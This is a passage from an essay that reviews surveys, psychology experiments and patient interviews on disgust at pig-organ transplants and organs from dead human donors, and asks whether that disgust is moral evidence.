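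Some people must have agreed with the statement about nausea, even though the average rating was only 2.88. The standard deviation was 1.80, and with that average it could not have been more than about 1.45 if no one had given a rating above the midpoint. The two figures together imply that at least about 6% agreed. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the share would be nearer a fifth. That is a crude estimate, from paid volunteers who don't represent the country, but it suggests that a minority of people do feel disgust at animal organs.

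The authors' other two studies, on the moral status of mixed creatures, also gave little sign that people found them confusing.

### How the question changes the answer

UNOS's *The public supports organ transplants from pigs* shows how much apparent support depends on how survey answers are presented. UNOS, an American transplant organisation, surveyed more than 1,400 adults in 2024 and announced that nearly nine in ten supported pig transplants. That figure combines the 58% who agreed with using pigs' organs and the 28% who answered "it depends". A person who would allow the transplants only for dying patients, or only if the pigs lived outdoors, would therefore count as a supporter. Someone looking for opposition could just as easily add the 28% to the 11% who disagreed.

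UNOS also asked whether people would accept a pig's organ themselves if the risks and benefits were similar to those of a human organ, and 64% said yes, compared with the 58% who agreed with the practice in general. Americans in the larger survey were warier about their own bodies than about other people's, so UNOS probably found the reverse because its question told people to assume similar risks and benefits.

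Padilla's team asked about pig organs under two conditions in a single questionnaire. While 57% were likely to take a pig's organ that worked as well as a human one and came much faster, only 36% would join an experiment to find out whether it worked. Because the organ comes from a pig in both questions, disgust at having part of a pig in one's body should be much the same in both. The drop of about 21 points must therefore come mainly from fear that the organ will fail or do harm, or from dislike of being experimented on. People whom disgust would stop are more likely to be found among the 24% who were unlikely to accept even the good organ, although that group also includes people with religious objections, people who care about pigs, and people who didn't believe the organ would be as good.

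Information can make people more or less willing to accept an animal's organ. In Haddow's *‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox*, a review of earlier surveys found that 80% to 90% of people would accept one if they needed it, but that support dropped significantly when researchers told them more or described the organ as inferior to a human one. *Attitudes toward pig islet xenotransplantation for type 1 diabetes* describes a 2005 study of 214 French patients with diabetes. In that study, 52% said they would accept islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin, from a pig, but only about 25% would after the researchers explained the possible risks.

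In Britain, by contrast, support rose from 65% to 67% after people had read about the transplants, probably because the French patients learned about risks, whereas the British respondents learned how breeders would house the pigs and screen them for infections. The Americans read a passage about gene editing, and Eisenson and colleagues report that 38% felt more comfortable afterwards and about 14% felt less comfortable. These shifts show that many of the original answers weren't firm convictions about right and wrong. That doesn't make the answers worthless, since anyone could reasonably change their mind on learning about risks or safeguards.

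A shift in moral judgment is harder to defend when people have learned nothing new about pig organs. In *Human or not*, a British experiment, people were more likely to call xenotransplantation morally justifiable when the researchers presented it together with living donation, in which a healthy person gives up an organ such as a kidney. Perhaps the comparison reminded them that surgeons already ask a lot of healthy people, which would be relevant. Or perhaps pig organs seemed less strange next to another unusual source. In that case, their judgment depended on how the questionnaire arranged its topics, which has no bearing on whether the transplants are wrong.

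Need also affects people's willingness to accept an animal organ. Eisenson and colleagues describe a National Kidney Foundation survey of 522 people with kidney disease, of whom 78% were strongly or somewhat supportive of pig kidneys. The most common attraction, mentioned by 55%, was avoiding time on dialysis, and the urgency of a person's need most influenced whether they would enter a trial. In the British survey, too, people would accept a pig's organ mainly if they were unlikely to survive until a human one became available. But acceptance under pressure doesn't prove that the revulsion has gone. A starving man may eat rotten meat while finding it as disgusting as ever, and his eating it doesn't show that he was wrong to be disgusted.

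### Why discussions bring out more disgust

People talk about disgust more in focus groups and interviews than they report it in surveys. The simplest explanation is that they can use their own words, whereas people filling in a questionnaire can't choose disgust if it isn't on the list of concerns. A long conversation also gives people time to picture the operation. Disgust responds strongly to vivid detail, so people who spend an hour imagining a pig's kidney inside their own abdomen may feel disgust that they wouldn't feel while ticking "probably should be allowed" on a phone.

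Group discussions may also produce some of the disgust they record. If one member of a group says that pigs are dirty, the others may start thinking about dirt and agree. Researchers who write up a discussion tend to quote its most striking remarks, and expressions of disgust are more memorable than expressions of indifference. People who volunteer to talk about animal organs for an hour may also care more about the subject than most people do.

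*When xenotransplantation enters the conversation* (Pacho, Martins de Barros and colleagues, 2026) describes four online meetings with five members of the public who helped to write the British questionnaire. They were supposed to improve the wording, but kept returning to whether humans have any right to use animals to prolong human life. One doubted that pigs care about a comfortable indoor home and thought they might just want to go outside. Another wondered whether treating animals as commodities would make children grow up cruel. Their chief concern was animal welfare, so discussion doesn't always lead to disgust and can also lead people to the sort of objection that Midgley hoped to find behind it.

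Interview answers can be hard to classify. In *Views of Living Donor Liver Transplant Recipients About Xenotransplantation in Türkiye*, a liver recipient explains why doctors should test an animal's organ thoroughly before using it: "It is an animal, after all." The speaker could be making a sensible point about infection, expressing a feeling that animals are unclean, or both. An interviewer can ask a further question to find out, but a few dozen interviews can't establish how common a reaction is across a country. A survey of a random sample is much better for that, even if its questions are blunt.

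### Sex, ethnicity and religion

In Britain, 74% of men and 57% of women supported the transplants. Women were also less accepting in the American survey. Women tend to report more disgust than men on psychologists' questionnaires, and they also tend to express more concern for animals, so the gap could come from either or from something else.

The difference between ethnic groups was larger. In Britain, support was 67% among white people and 34% among black people. Only about 60 respondents, or about 2% of the sample, were black, so the 34% figure could easily be off by ten points, but that is far less than the 33-point gap. Padilla and colleagues found lower acceptance among racial minorities in the United States, and UNOS found less support among black respondents.

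Al-Haboubi and colleagues think trust is part of the explanation. Black and Asian people in Britain have had worse experiences of healthcare than others and have less confidence in doctors and the government. They are also among the people with the greatest unmet need for organs. Ethnic minority participants in the *Human or not* experiment strongly opposed pig transplants but supported more encouragement of human donation by the health service, so they did not oppose transplants as such. A person who refuses an experimental organ because doctors have treated her family badly has a good reason for caution. Her refusal is not evidence that she feels revulsion or misunderstands the science.

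In Britain, 42% of Muslims supported the transplants, compared with 65% of Christians and 68% of people with no religion. Only 17% of Muslims would accept a pig's organ themselves, even if they were unlikely to survive until a human one became available. This gap between support and acceptance makes sense if many Muslims think the ban on pigs applies only to Muslims.

In the American survey, by contrast, 58% of the 124 Muslims were comfortable with having a pig's organ themselves, more than in the sample as a whole. But the group was unusual in that more than three-quarters were men, and 23% either needed an organ or were already on a waiting list. Muslims were still far more likely than other respondents to name religion as their main concern, and about half would have felt better about an organ from a monkey or a cow.

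Many Muslim scholars allow animal-to-human transplants when nothing else will save the patient. In *Moral approval of xenotransplantation in Egypt*, Sheikh Mohammed Tarawneh explains that a pig's organ is permissible only if there is no alternative. A believer can follow this rule without feeling any disgust. Some people who grow up with the rule come to find pigs disgusting, but their disgust results from the rule and gives no further reason to follow it.

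Jewish law also forbids eating pigs and gives priority to saving life. Tarabeih, Weil Lotan and Na'amnih (2026), in *Xenotransplantation of Porcine-Derived Products*, found a small difference between the opinions of Muslims and Jews that was not statistically significant. In the American survey, Jewish respondents were especially worried about infection. People with no religion were the most likely to have bad feelings about killing pigs for organs, so unease about the practice is not limited to believers.

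### What a majority can't settle

Majority opinion doesn't determine what is right, and most Americans in 1958 were wrong about interracial marriage. But the survey figures still matter to Kass's argument, because it rests on *general* revulsion. If most people aren't revolted, a defender of repugnance can't use that argument and must explain why the minority's reaction deserves more trust than the majority's calm. Perhaps the minority has noticed something about the pigs, but the defender would need to identify it.

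Supporters of xenotransplantation can't use the surveys to prove that it is permissible either. A scandal at one breeding farm could cut British approval from 65% to 45% while leaving pigs and patients elsewhere no worse off, and that drop wouldn't make the transplants wrong. Many respondents also knew little about the subject. Among British people who had heard of the transplants before the survey, 75% were in favour, compared with 47% of those who hadn't. Familiarity may have corrected people's first impressions or only dulled them, and people who already liked medical technology may have been more likely to read about the transplants.

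Even a perfect measurement of disgust at pig organs would mean little unless researchers also knew how often people feel disgust at wrong medical practices and at harmless ones. Researchers could estimate these rates by asking the same people about many procedures, including some that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as taking a kidney from a prisoner by force, and some that nearly everyone accepts, such as draining an abscess. If draining the abscess disgusted more people than taking the prisoner's kidney did, researchers could learn very little about whether a pig kidney transplant was wrong from how much disgust it caused.

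## Experiments and interviews on what people think an organ carries

The surveys don't explain why many people who eat pork recoil at the idea of receiving a pig's kidney. One difference, according to Social Science Space's *the mystery of xenotransplantation for social sciences* (2025), is that people can eat meat without thinking about the animal, whereas a transplanted organ stays in the patient, "carrying its origin with it." A pig's kidney carries pig cells and DNA, and perhaps pig viruses. Some people seem to think it also carries something of the pig's character, and others feel that it is tainted but can't say by what. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly by asking about hypothetical transplants from human donors.

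### Contagion and essences

Paul Rozin, one of the psychologists who defined core disgust, and Carol Nemeroff asked people how they would feel about wearing a sweater that someone else had worn. People were extremely uncomfortable with the idea of wearing Hitler's. Mother Teresa's appealed to them a little, but much less strongly than Hitler's repelled them, according to *Essentialist Beliefs About Bodily Transplants in the United States and India* (Meyer, Leslie and colleagues, 2013). Psychologists use the term contagion for this sense that a bad character spreads by contact, as dirt does.

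In 1994 Rozin and two colleagues divided people's aversion to indirect contact with someone who has AIDS into four parts: dislike of strangers, fear of infection, a sense of moral taint, and a sense that misfortune is contagious. Only infection can actually spread through an object. A pig's kidney can also carry an infection, but a pig can't be guilty of anything that would morally taint its kidney.

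The idea of contagion leaves open what passes from one thing to another. Nemeroff and Rozin suggested that people vaguely imagine an "essence" or "soul stuff." Psychological essentialism is more specific: it is the belief that something hidden inside a creature makes it what it is and causes its traits. People can hold this belief without any view about what that something is. Even young children expect an animal to stay the same kind of animal, with the same habits, when somebody changes how it looks. The belief is often a good guide, since a tiger cub does grow up to behave like a tiger because of something inside it. People go wrong when they suppose that this something fills the whole body and travels with any piece of it.

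Arthur Conan Doyle based a Sherlock Holmes story on the mistaken idea that body parts and fluids carry the traits of their source. In "The Adventure of the Creeping Man," a professor injects himself with a serum from langur monkeys to stay young, and becomes aggressive and unusually good at climbing. Some transplant recipients have reported milder changes. Claire Sylvia, an American who received the heart and lungs of an 18-year-old motorcyclist, wrote in 1997 that she had begun to crave beer and feel more masculine. In a 1990 study by the psychologist Carl Johnson, most of the children thought that a heart from a mean person would make the recipient less kind.

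### A murderer's heart

In *Moral contagion attitudes towards potential organ transplants in British and Japanese adults* (2011), Hood, Gjersoe and colleagues applied the question about the sweater to organs. People rated how happy they would be to receive a transplant, first from an unidentified donor and then after learning that the donor was a violent murderer or a volunteer worker. Their ratings fell a lot for the murderer and rose much less for the volunteer. A second study found the same pattern for livers as well as hearts. The donor's character mattered more for organs than for the comparison items, and in a third study it mattered more to Japanese participants than to English ones.

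This disgust does respond to wrongdoing, as Kass's argument requires, but it is directed at the transplant instead of the murder. A murderer who agrees to donate his heart does something good, and a patient who accepts it harms nobody. If people feel the same kind of disgust at a pig's kidney, they can't be responding to anything the pig did. They could still be responding to what people did to the pig, but then the pig would be the victim, and people don't usually feel contaminated by murder victims the way they do by murderers.

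The experiment also did not establish what people were afraid of. Meyer and colleagues list several possibilities. People might think a murderer's heart would make them violent. They might feel "creeped out" without expecting anything to happen to them. They might worry about what their friends would think, or assume that murderers have damaged their hearts by taking drugs. Only the first is essentialism, so the researchers designed a survey that asked about it separately.

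### Eight people, a pig and a chimpanzee

The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and 140 in India through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each imagined needing a heart transplant, a blood transfusion or an invented procedure called a DNA transplant, and also imagined their infant needing it. The infant scenario helped to rule out a kind of placebo effect, because an adult who knows he has a murderer's heart might start to act like a murderer, but a baby wouldn't know. Whether the recipient was the participant or the infant made no important difference to the results.

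Respondents then considered ten possible sources, which the researchers grouped in pairs:

- **Similar:** a close relative, and a person of the same sex, sexual orientation, age and background. The survey left out the relative for heart transplants, because the relative would have had to die.
- **Different:** a person of the other sex, and a person of a different sexual orientation.
- **Positive:** a person with a high IQ, and a well-known philanthropist.
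- **Negative:** a convicted murderer, and a homeless person.
- **Animal:** a pig and a chimpanzee.

The survey described all ten as healthy and compatible. For each one, people rated how much they would like to receive the transplant. They also rated whether the recipient's personality or behaviour would become more like the source's, and whether the recipient's luck would change. The researchers averaged these two answers into a score for *change*. People then rated how "creeped out" or "contaminated" they would feel and how differently others would come to see them. The average of those two answers appears below as *taint*. All scores run from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning the most liking, change or taint.

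| Source | Liking, US | Liking, India | Change, US | Change, India | Taint, US | Taint, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 6.45 | 6.10 | 1.54 | 2.44 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| Positive | 6.02 | 5.94 | 1.84 | 2.94 | 1.74 | 2.71 |
| Different | 4.87 | 4.54 | 1.67 | 2.65 | 1.97 | 2.83 |
| Negative | 3.53 | 3.75 | 1.86 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.47 |
| Animal | 2.48 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 3.61 | 4.45 | 5.19 |

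Both groups liked the animals least, even less than the murderer and the homeless person. Meyer and colleagues combined the ratings for the pig and the chimpanzee, so the figures don't show which animal bothered people more.

Participants also gave the animals the highest scores for change. About 52% of Americans and 70% of Indians scored them higher than people like themselves, while only 10% and 13% scored them lower. Careless answers would have been about equally likely to be higher or lower, so some people seem to think that an animal's organ would affect who they are. But most Americans didn't think it likely. Their average of 2.22 is nearer to 1, which on the question about personality meant "definitely would not change," than to 4, which meant "not sure."

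The survey also asked whether someone who received a transplant from a pig would *be* a pig afterwards. This was ruled out completely by 85 of the Americans and 74 of the Indians. These participants still gave animal donors higher scores for change than human donors like themselves, 1.97 against 1.45 in the United States and 3.07 against 2.10 in India. Many of them therefore thought a pig's heart might make its recipient a little more pig-like, though still human.

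That combination bears on a dispute about whether people believe in essences at all. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that people may believe only in rules connecting kinds with traits, such as that tigers have stripes. In the simplest version of his view, people expect pig-like behaviour from pigs because they are pigs, so they should expect none from a human with a pig's heart. Anyone who does expect it must think something in the heart can produce the behaviour by itself.

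In Princeton University's *It matters where it comes from*, researcher Sarah-Jane Leslie says patients might struggle with the belief that an animal's organ "will profoundly change who they are." Some might, but the American scores suggest a faint suspicion more than a belief in profound change. Taint was a much bigger part of the reaction. When the organ came from an animal instead of a person like themselves, Americans' score for change rose by 0.68 points and their score for taint by 3.03. In India the rises were 1.17 and 2.77.

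People's own explanations are consistent with this. When Americans explained their ratings of the animals, 26% said they would feel disgusted or worried about what others would think, and only 4% mentioned taking on the animal's traits. The most common concern was safety or health, which 56% mentioned even though they had been told that the organs were healthy. Just 5% mentioned anything moral.

When the source was human, 29% of the same Americans gave a moral explanation for the philanthropist and the person with a high IQ, and 17% did for the murderer and the homeless person. This weakens one reply Kass could make, that people often can't put a moral perception into words. A better reply is that the survey asked people whether they would like to receive the organ, not whether accepting it would be wrong. Even so, if a sense of wrongdoing caused their dislike of animal organs, it is odd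 that so few mentioned it.

### Money, pacemakers and skin

To test whether people think that anything from a murderer carries something of him, even if it was never part of his body, Meyer and colleagues asked another 34 Americans and 29 Indians about a gift of money towards necessary medical treatment. The Americans imagined receiving $2,000 and the Indians 100,000 rupees. The researchers left out the pig and the chimpanzee because animals can't give money.

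Respondents didn't seem to think that money could pass on a personality. They gave no higher scores for change when the money came from positive or negative givers than when it came from people like themselves, and fewer than 1% of their explanations mentioned taking on someone's traits. Yet they disliked taking money from the murderer and the homeless person. Americans rated the idea 2.96 for liking, compared with 6.21 for money from someone like themselves, and their taint score rose from 1.09 to 2.65. Kindness may explain some of this, since few people want to take $2,000 from someone who is homeless. But the result suggests that people can feel tainted by a gift they don't expect to change them.

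The final study compared a heart with a used pacemaker and a skin graft. Each of the 136 American and 253 Indian respondents considered one of the three from twelve possible donors and answered in percentages. Six donors were admirable, such as a charity worker and a talented musician. The other six were a thief, a gambler, a murderer, a homeless person, a person with schizophrenia and a person with a low IQ.

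Americans' answers about becoming more like the donor did not rise and fall with their answers about feeling contaminated, as they should have if the expected change caused the feeling. They rated the possibility of becoming more like the donor at 8.4% for a heart and about 3% for a pacemaker or a skin graft, but they did not expect the heart to make them feel more contaminated than the other two. They also thought they were slightly more likely to take after the admirable people (6.9%) than the others (3.8%), but they expected to feel about twice as contaminated by the others (28% against 14%).

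Indian respondents rated the possibility of change at about 24% for all three items. They may believe that a person's essence can transfer to a pacemaker worn in the chest for years. They also gave higher ratings than Americans on nearly every question, so some of the difference between the countries may come from how people use a rating scale. The last two studies included no animals, so nobody has tested whether the two reactions diverge in the same way for a pig's kidney.

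### Feeling contaminated and being changed

A person who says "I would feel contaminated" is predicting a feeling. The prediction may be wrong, because people often misjudge how they will feel after an operation, but if the feeling comes, no fact about kidneys can show that the patient doesn't have it. "I would be changed" expresses a belief about what a kidney does, and as far as anyone knows that belief is false, however many people hold it. A kidney filters blood, balances salts and releases hormones, and no one has found a way for it to store or pass on a pig's temperament.

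Transplant patients do change. They have more energy, they are relieved to be alive, and they take powerful drugs. *‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox* mentions that anti-rejection drugs can cause sugar cravings. It also describes the work of Paul Pearsall and colleagues, who reported that some recipients acquired tastes in food, music and art that matched those of donors they knew nothing about. But people have so many tastes that a determined researcher could find a few matches between almost any two people. The matches would be evidence of transfer only if they were more common between recipients and their own donors than between recipients and randomly chosen donors.

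The same article quotes a patient with Parkinson's disease who thought that adding a few pig cells to a brain would be fine, but that replacing half the cerebrum would replace much of the personality. This view is sensible, because damage to the brain does change people, but it gives no reason to worry about a kidney.

If a woman is disgusted by a pig's kidney only because she thinks it would make her more like a pig, her disgust rests on a mistake. Once she learns this, the disgust should no longer support her belief that the transplant is wrong. Even if the kidney would change her, that would be only weak support for her belief. Steroids can alter a patient's mood, and doctors warn patients about this and let them decide. Doctors should do the same for a kidney that had a slight effect on character.

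A feeling of contamination is not a belief about kidneys, so teaching people biology cannot refute it. Anyone who uses the feeling as evidence therefore has to say what it is a sign of. If it is a sign of germs, a laboratory can test the kidney for them. It is an unreliable sign of wrongdoing, because people often feel it when nobody has done anything wrong. Respondents said they would feel contaminated by grafts from a group that included people who were merely poor, ill or not very clever, but accepting a skin graft from a person with schizophrenia, for example, wrongs nobody.

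### Living with pig cells

The people in these experiments were imagining a transplant they would almost certainly never need. In the early 1990s, doctors in Sweden gave insulin-producing pig cells to a group of people with diabetes, who were among the first in the world to receive them. The ethnologist Susanne Lundin interviewed these patients, who told her they would do anything to survive. But Lundin (2022) recalls that they expressed more mixed feelings in longer conversations. At some point everyone made a joke such as "Oops, I sat on my little pig's tail," and more than one patient greeted her with a grunt.

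Lundin believes the jokes disguised unease about blurring the line between species, which troubled the patients more than the risk of viruses did. Jokes are ambiguous, and people make them about all sorts of operations. One patient was more direct, picturing "tiny pig cells that I have no control over" and wondering how the transplant might "change me as a person," but adding that this didn't mean growing a tail. Meyer's respondents later also thought that a pig's organ might change them but wouldn't turn them into pigs.

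The unease depended on the organ. One person was comfortable with the cells but not with a pig's heart, because "the heart is the seat of the personality." Others were untroubled by any of it, including one who felt like "a cog in the machine of nature." Several people disliked breeders putting human DNA into pigs. One said it was all right to have something of an animal inside, but creepy that the pig was becoming human and "kind of taking over." This person saw the human as contaminating the pig, so the gene edits that make a kidney safer could also make it more disturbing.

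These patients had all agreed to the transplant, so the people most disgusted by pigs had presumably already declined. That makes the remaining unease more telling. Such feelings can evidently persist after someone consents to a transplant, and even while they live with one.

### Waiting for a kidney

One might expect people who need an organ to feel less disgust. In 2002 and 2003 the Dutch psychologist Leonieke Kranenburg and colleagues interviewed 61 patients who were waiting for a kidney or about to join the waiting list. The patients had two interviews, two weeks apart, and in between they read a brochure about the different kinds of transplant, with their likely waiting times and risks (Kranenburg 2007).

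Before reading the information, 67% of the patients said they would accept an animal's organ. Afterwards, 54% did. The patients knew more by then, so ignorance can't have been the only reason for their reluctance. Most of those who changed their minds said they now wanted the safest option, which has little to do with disgust. Dutch newspapers were also covering swine fever and mad cow disease heavily at the time, which may have made the patients more cautious.

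Kranenburg's figures suggest that having no alternative made patients much more willing to accept an animal's kidney, but being sicker did not. At the first interview, patients with a better quality of life and those who had spent less time on dialysis were more accepting, although this difference disappeared after the brochure. About two-thirds would rather have waited four years for a deceased-donor kidney than take an animal's at once, but 80% would have taken the animal's if nothing else could save their lives. When the patients ranked their options, more than half put an animal's kidney last at both interviews, behind one from a paid donor, which would have been illegal. Many were uncomfortable with the thought of having an animal's organ, but their main fear was for their health.

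Seven patients said at both interviews that they would never accept a pig's kidney. One gave an essentialist reason: "if you take animal stuff you'll become like that animal yourself." Another said that God had set a border between humans and animals. The brochure changed none of their minds, but it covered waiting times and medical risks and wasn't written to answer either objection. Eleven other patients said at both interviews that they would prefer an animal's kidney to a four-year wait. They found an organ from an animal less disturbing than one from a human being.

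Later studies of patients have found more enthusiasm. In *Xenotransplantation and the Role of the Patient Voice*, 17 of 20 American kidney patients and eight of ten carers reacted positively to the idea. Because the carers were almost as favourable as the patients, personally needing a kidney may not explain the greater enthusiasm, though carers also have a large stake. Most of the 18 Turkish dialysis patients in *Acceptance of xenotransplantation by patients waiting for organ donation* (2023) said they would accept an animal's organ unconditionally.

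*Views of Living Donor Liver Transplant Recipients About Xenotransplantation in Türkiye* reports interviews with 20 people who had already received a human liver, 17 of them from a living relative. All were Muslim. Fourteen said an animal's organ would be acceptable if there were no other option. One would refuse a pig's organ "even if I were about to die right now," and another ruled out pigs and dogs but would accept a liver from a sheep, a goat or a cow. If the only problem were having animal flesh in the body, a sheep's liver would have been no better than a pig's. These patients were applying a rule about particular animals, though they may also have felt disgust.

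For some of the patients interviewed, an organ also carried a debt. One man said of the nephew who gave him part of his liver, "I owe him for the rest of my life." Another, whose child had been his donor, liked the prospect that with animal organs "people will not be beholden to anyone." To such patients, a pig's liver might seem to carry less obligation than a human one.

One participant feared becoming a source of contagion himself. He imagined neighbours telling one another not to drink water from the hand of a man with a pig's organ, although he thought they would get used to it in time. Meyer's taint score includes this sort of worry about reputation. A patient who feels no disgust may still have good reason to fear other people's. That fear is evidence about how the neighbours might react, not about whether the transplant is wrong.

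The Turkish researchers contrast their patients with healthy people in a Japanese study, 77% of whom said they would feel uncomfortable with an animal's organ. They attribute the difference to the patients' experience of serious illness. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this because the two groups differed in country and religion as well as health, and they answered different questions. A person can be uncomfortable with an organ and accept it anyway, as many of the Americans in Padilla's survey expected to do. The liver recipients also no longer needed an organ, and their transplants had all gone well, because the researchers had excluded anyone whose body had rejected the transplant or who had complications.

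### Correction, adaptation or selection

Recipients of pig kidneys sound calmer than most people who only imagine having one. Eisenson and colleagues report that, in interviews, two of the longest-living recipients talked mainly about renewed hope and a better quality of life. Although both had lost their pig kidneys, they defined a successful transplant much as recipients of human kidneys do.

The National Kidney Foundation's *Two Kidney Xenotransplant Recipients Share What It Was Like to Make History* (2026) profiles Tim Andrews and Towana Looney, the New York patient who kept her pig kidney for 130 days. Looney agreed to the operation as soon as her doctors suggested it. When her relatives and the pastors of her church objected to using animals' organs in people, she replied that they ate meat and asked how this was so different. Andrews's family thought he was "nuts." He named the kidney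 Wilma and told his doctors that he was willing to die if they learned something from it. Neither recipient mentions feeling disgusted or changed by the pig. The foundation supports the research and publishes such stories to encourage patients, so it may be less likely than other sources to include complaints.

Their calm has three possible explanations. One is *correction*, in which they were disgusted at first and then learned that they had been wrong to believe, for example, that the kidney would change them. Another is *adaptation*, in which they got used to the kidney, as people get used to a smell, without learning anything that bears on whether the transplant was right. A patient who can't easily give the organ back also has a strong motive to stop minding it. The third is *selection*, in which they were never disgusted, because people who are disgusted don't volunteer.

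Selection can make recipients much less disgusted as a group than other patients, without anyone's feelings changing. In a hypothetical case, surgeons offer pig kidneys to 100 patients, 20 of whom find the idea revolting. If 18 of those 20 refuse and everyone else accepts, only two of the 82 recipients, or about 2%, will have been disgusted. A researcher who compared recipients with the other patients on the waiting list might wrongly conclude that living with a pig's kidney had reduced their disgust.

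Looney's immediate consent and Andrews's search for a hospital that would take him both suggest selection. Andrews did have reservations at first, but they faded when the Bishop of New Hampshire sent him a document saying that God had put animals on Earth to serve people. This looks more like correction than adaptation, because he was reconsidering for a reason, whether or not it was a good one. But it happened before the operation, so living with the kidney can't have caused it.

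The three explanations affect the moral argument differently. If disgust disappears when people discover that a pig's kidney doesn't alter their character, it depended on a false belief, which is a reason to give less weight to the same disgust in others. If it fades through habit, its disappearance means very little, because people can grow callous. If the explanation is selection, the people who refused are as disgusted as before, and their disgust has the same value as evidence.

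A clinical trial could help to distinguish selection, habit and correction. Before people decided whether to accept a pig's kidney, researchers would ask them how much it disgusted them and whether they expected it to change them. They would ask everyone again a year later, including those who refused. If the recipients had been less disgusted than the refusers from the start and hardly changed, that would indicate selection. If disgust faded at the same rate in all the recipients, whatever they had expected, habit would be the more likely cause. The clearest sign of correction would be disgust that faded mainly in recipients who had expected the kidney to change them and found that it hadn't.

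## Reactions to organs from dead human donors

Most patients who try a pig's kidney would rather have a human one, which usually comes from someone who has died. People find corpses disgusting too, and some recoil at the idea of having part of one put inside them. Yet few people now think this disgust shows that transplants from the dead are wrong. Anyone who treats disgust at pig organs as moral evidence has to explain why the two cases differ.

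Disgust at receiving an organ is also different from disgust at donating one. A person who recoils at a pig's kidney is usually imagining it inside their own body. Much of the research on human organs is instead about how people feel about surgeons removing their organs after death, and someone who hates that idea might still be glad to receive a stranger's liver.

### Choosing a replacement

*Animal, Mechanical, and Me* (Haddow, 2019) contains the most direct comparison of reactions to receiving organs. In 2016 the sociologist Gill Haddow surveyed 1,550 pupils aged 11 to 17 at state secondary schools across Scotland. The pupils imagined that an organ such as their heart or liver had stopped working, and ranked five ways of replacing it. The table shows their first choices.

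| Replacement | Pupils | Share of all pupils | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ grown from their own cells | 345 | 22.3% | 34% |
| Spare organ from a living person they knew | 336 | 21.7% | 33% |
| Organ from a stranger who had recently died | 179 | 11.5% | 18% |
| Mechanical device | 123 | 7.9% | 12% |
| Organ from a pig | 25 | 1.6% | 2% |

The other 35% didn't know or preferred not to say. Among the pupils who chose, about seven times as many wanted an organ from a dead stranger as wanted one from a pig.

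First choices exaggerate differences like this. If every pupil slightly preferred a dead stranger's organ to a pig's, nobody would put the pig's first, even if all of them would accept it. The question also can't show how much the pupils minded that a donor was dead, because the dead donor was a stranger and the living one was somebody they knew.

Some pupils disliked that the donor was dead ("that's weird") or feared that a dead person's organs wouldn't work. Others didn't want a stranger's organ because they wouldn't know how the person had lived, or because it would be "kind of gross". But pupils who favoured these organs also mentioned the donor's death, as a reason to use organs that would otherwise go to waste.

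The comments about pigs were harsher. Pupils called pigs disgusting, vile, rank and full of disease, and many wrote only "It's a pig." Several thought a pig's organ would make them "part pig." Haddow found no similar comments about turning into a dead donor. Both reactions include disgust at having something foreign in the body, but concerns about dirt and species come up mainly with pigs, while concerns about death and an unknown past come up mainly with human donors.

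The results are less lopsided when people are asked about each kind of organ separately. Haddow describes Swedish research by Margareta Sanner in which 77% of people were willing to accept an organ from a relative, 69% one from a dead person, 63% an artificial one and 40% one from an animal. Lasco, in *The Cultural Anxieties of Xenotransplantation*, describes these figures as preferences, but they add up to 249%, so people must have been able to say yes to more than one kind. Sanner's respondents were clearly warier of organs from animals than of organs from the dead. Still, nearly a third did not say yes to an organ from a dead person, even though Swedish surgeons had been transplanting such organs for decades.

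The British experiment on pig organs and human donation tested whether reactions to one affect reactions to the other. Its 3,142 participants considered deceased donation, living donation or donating tissue for research, and some also read about pig organs as an alternative. The researchers wondered whether pig organs would act as a decoy, a less appealing option that makes human donation look better by comparison. Mentioning them had no effect on support for human donation. If some people dislike the thought of a dead person's organ, presenting a pig's organ as the alternative doesn't seem to make them more supportive of donation.

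### Recipients of human organs

Recipients of a dead person's organ sometimes find it disturbing. *Recipient as Cannibal* (LaFleur, 2005) quotes a liver recipient who would wake at night and realise that he had taken in a piece of the donor, "as if I had eaten him to stay alive."

In *Some Must Die*, Youngner (2003) describes similar reactions among patients he treated as a psychiatrist. Months after a kidney transplant, a woman in her sixties had a recurring nightmare in which a dead man called her name and beckoned. She was certain he was her donor. Years before, her six-year-old son had died after a car hit him, and doctors had told her that if she wanted his ventilator turned off, she would have to do it herself. The nightmares became less frequent after she talked about her guilt over his death. Another patient, waiting for a liver, feared that the donor would come back to haunt her,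 and overcame this fear by talking to staff and transplant recipients.

Much of this distress is guilt rather than disgust. Patients waiting for an organ know that somebody has to die before they can have it, and some catch themselves hoping for bad weather because it causes fatal accidents. Doctors have called this "rainy day syndrome." These patients did not cause anyone's death, so their guilt is not evidence that they have done wrong. A pig kidney transplant is more closely connected to a death, because someone kills the pig to supply the organ, but few of the recipients or would-be recipients in the interviews seem to have felt guilty about that.

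### The ick factor

Researchers who study organ donation use the term "ick factor" for disgust at the idea of removing or transplanting organs. They measure it by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "the idea of organ donation is somewhat disgusting." The questionnaire also covers bodily integrity (the feeling that a body should stay whole), mistrust of doctors, and a "jinx" factor, the superstition that signing up to donate will bring bad luck.

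In 2011, Ronan O'Carroll and colleagues found that disgust and worries about bodily integrity distinguished people who had joined the British donor register from people who hadn't. Doherty, Dolan and colleagues (2017) summarise this work in *Circumventing the “Ick” Factor* and report their own survey in Irish shopping centres, in which each extra point on the ick scale was associated with half the odds of being willing to donate.

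Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2023), in *Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status*, studied 756 people in Wales, where the law assumes that adults consent to donation unless they opt out. In the sample, 383 people had opted in, 56 had opted out and 317 had done nothing. After the researchers adjusted for the other attitudes, each extra point on the seven-point ick scale multiplied the odds of opting in, rather than doing nothing, by 0.79. A person with a 50% chance of opting in would have about a 44% chance if they were one point more disgusted.

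Disgust had no clear connection with opting out. People who opted out tended to think a body should stay whole. This suggests that disgust makes people put off signing up without convincing them that donation is wrong. But only 56 people had opted out, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The attitudes are also hard to separate, since the correlation between the ick factor and bodily integrity was 0.72. In the same analysis, people who were more worried about a jinx were more likely to opt in, an odd result that is a reason to be cautious about the others.

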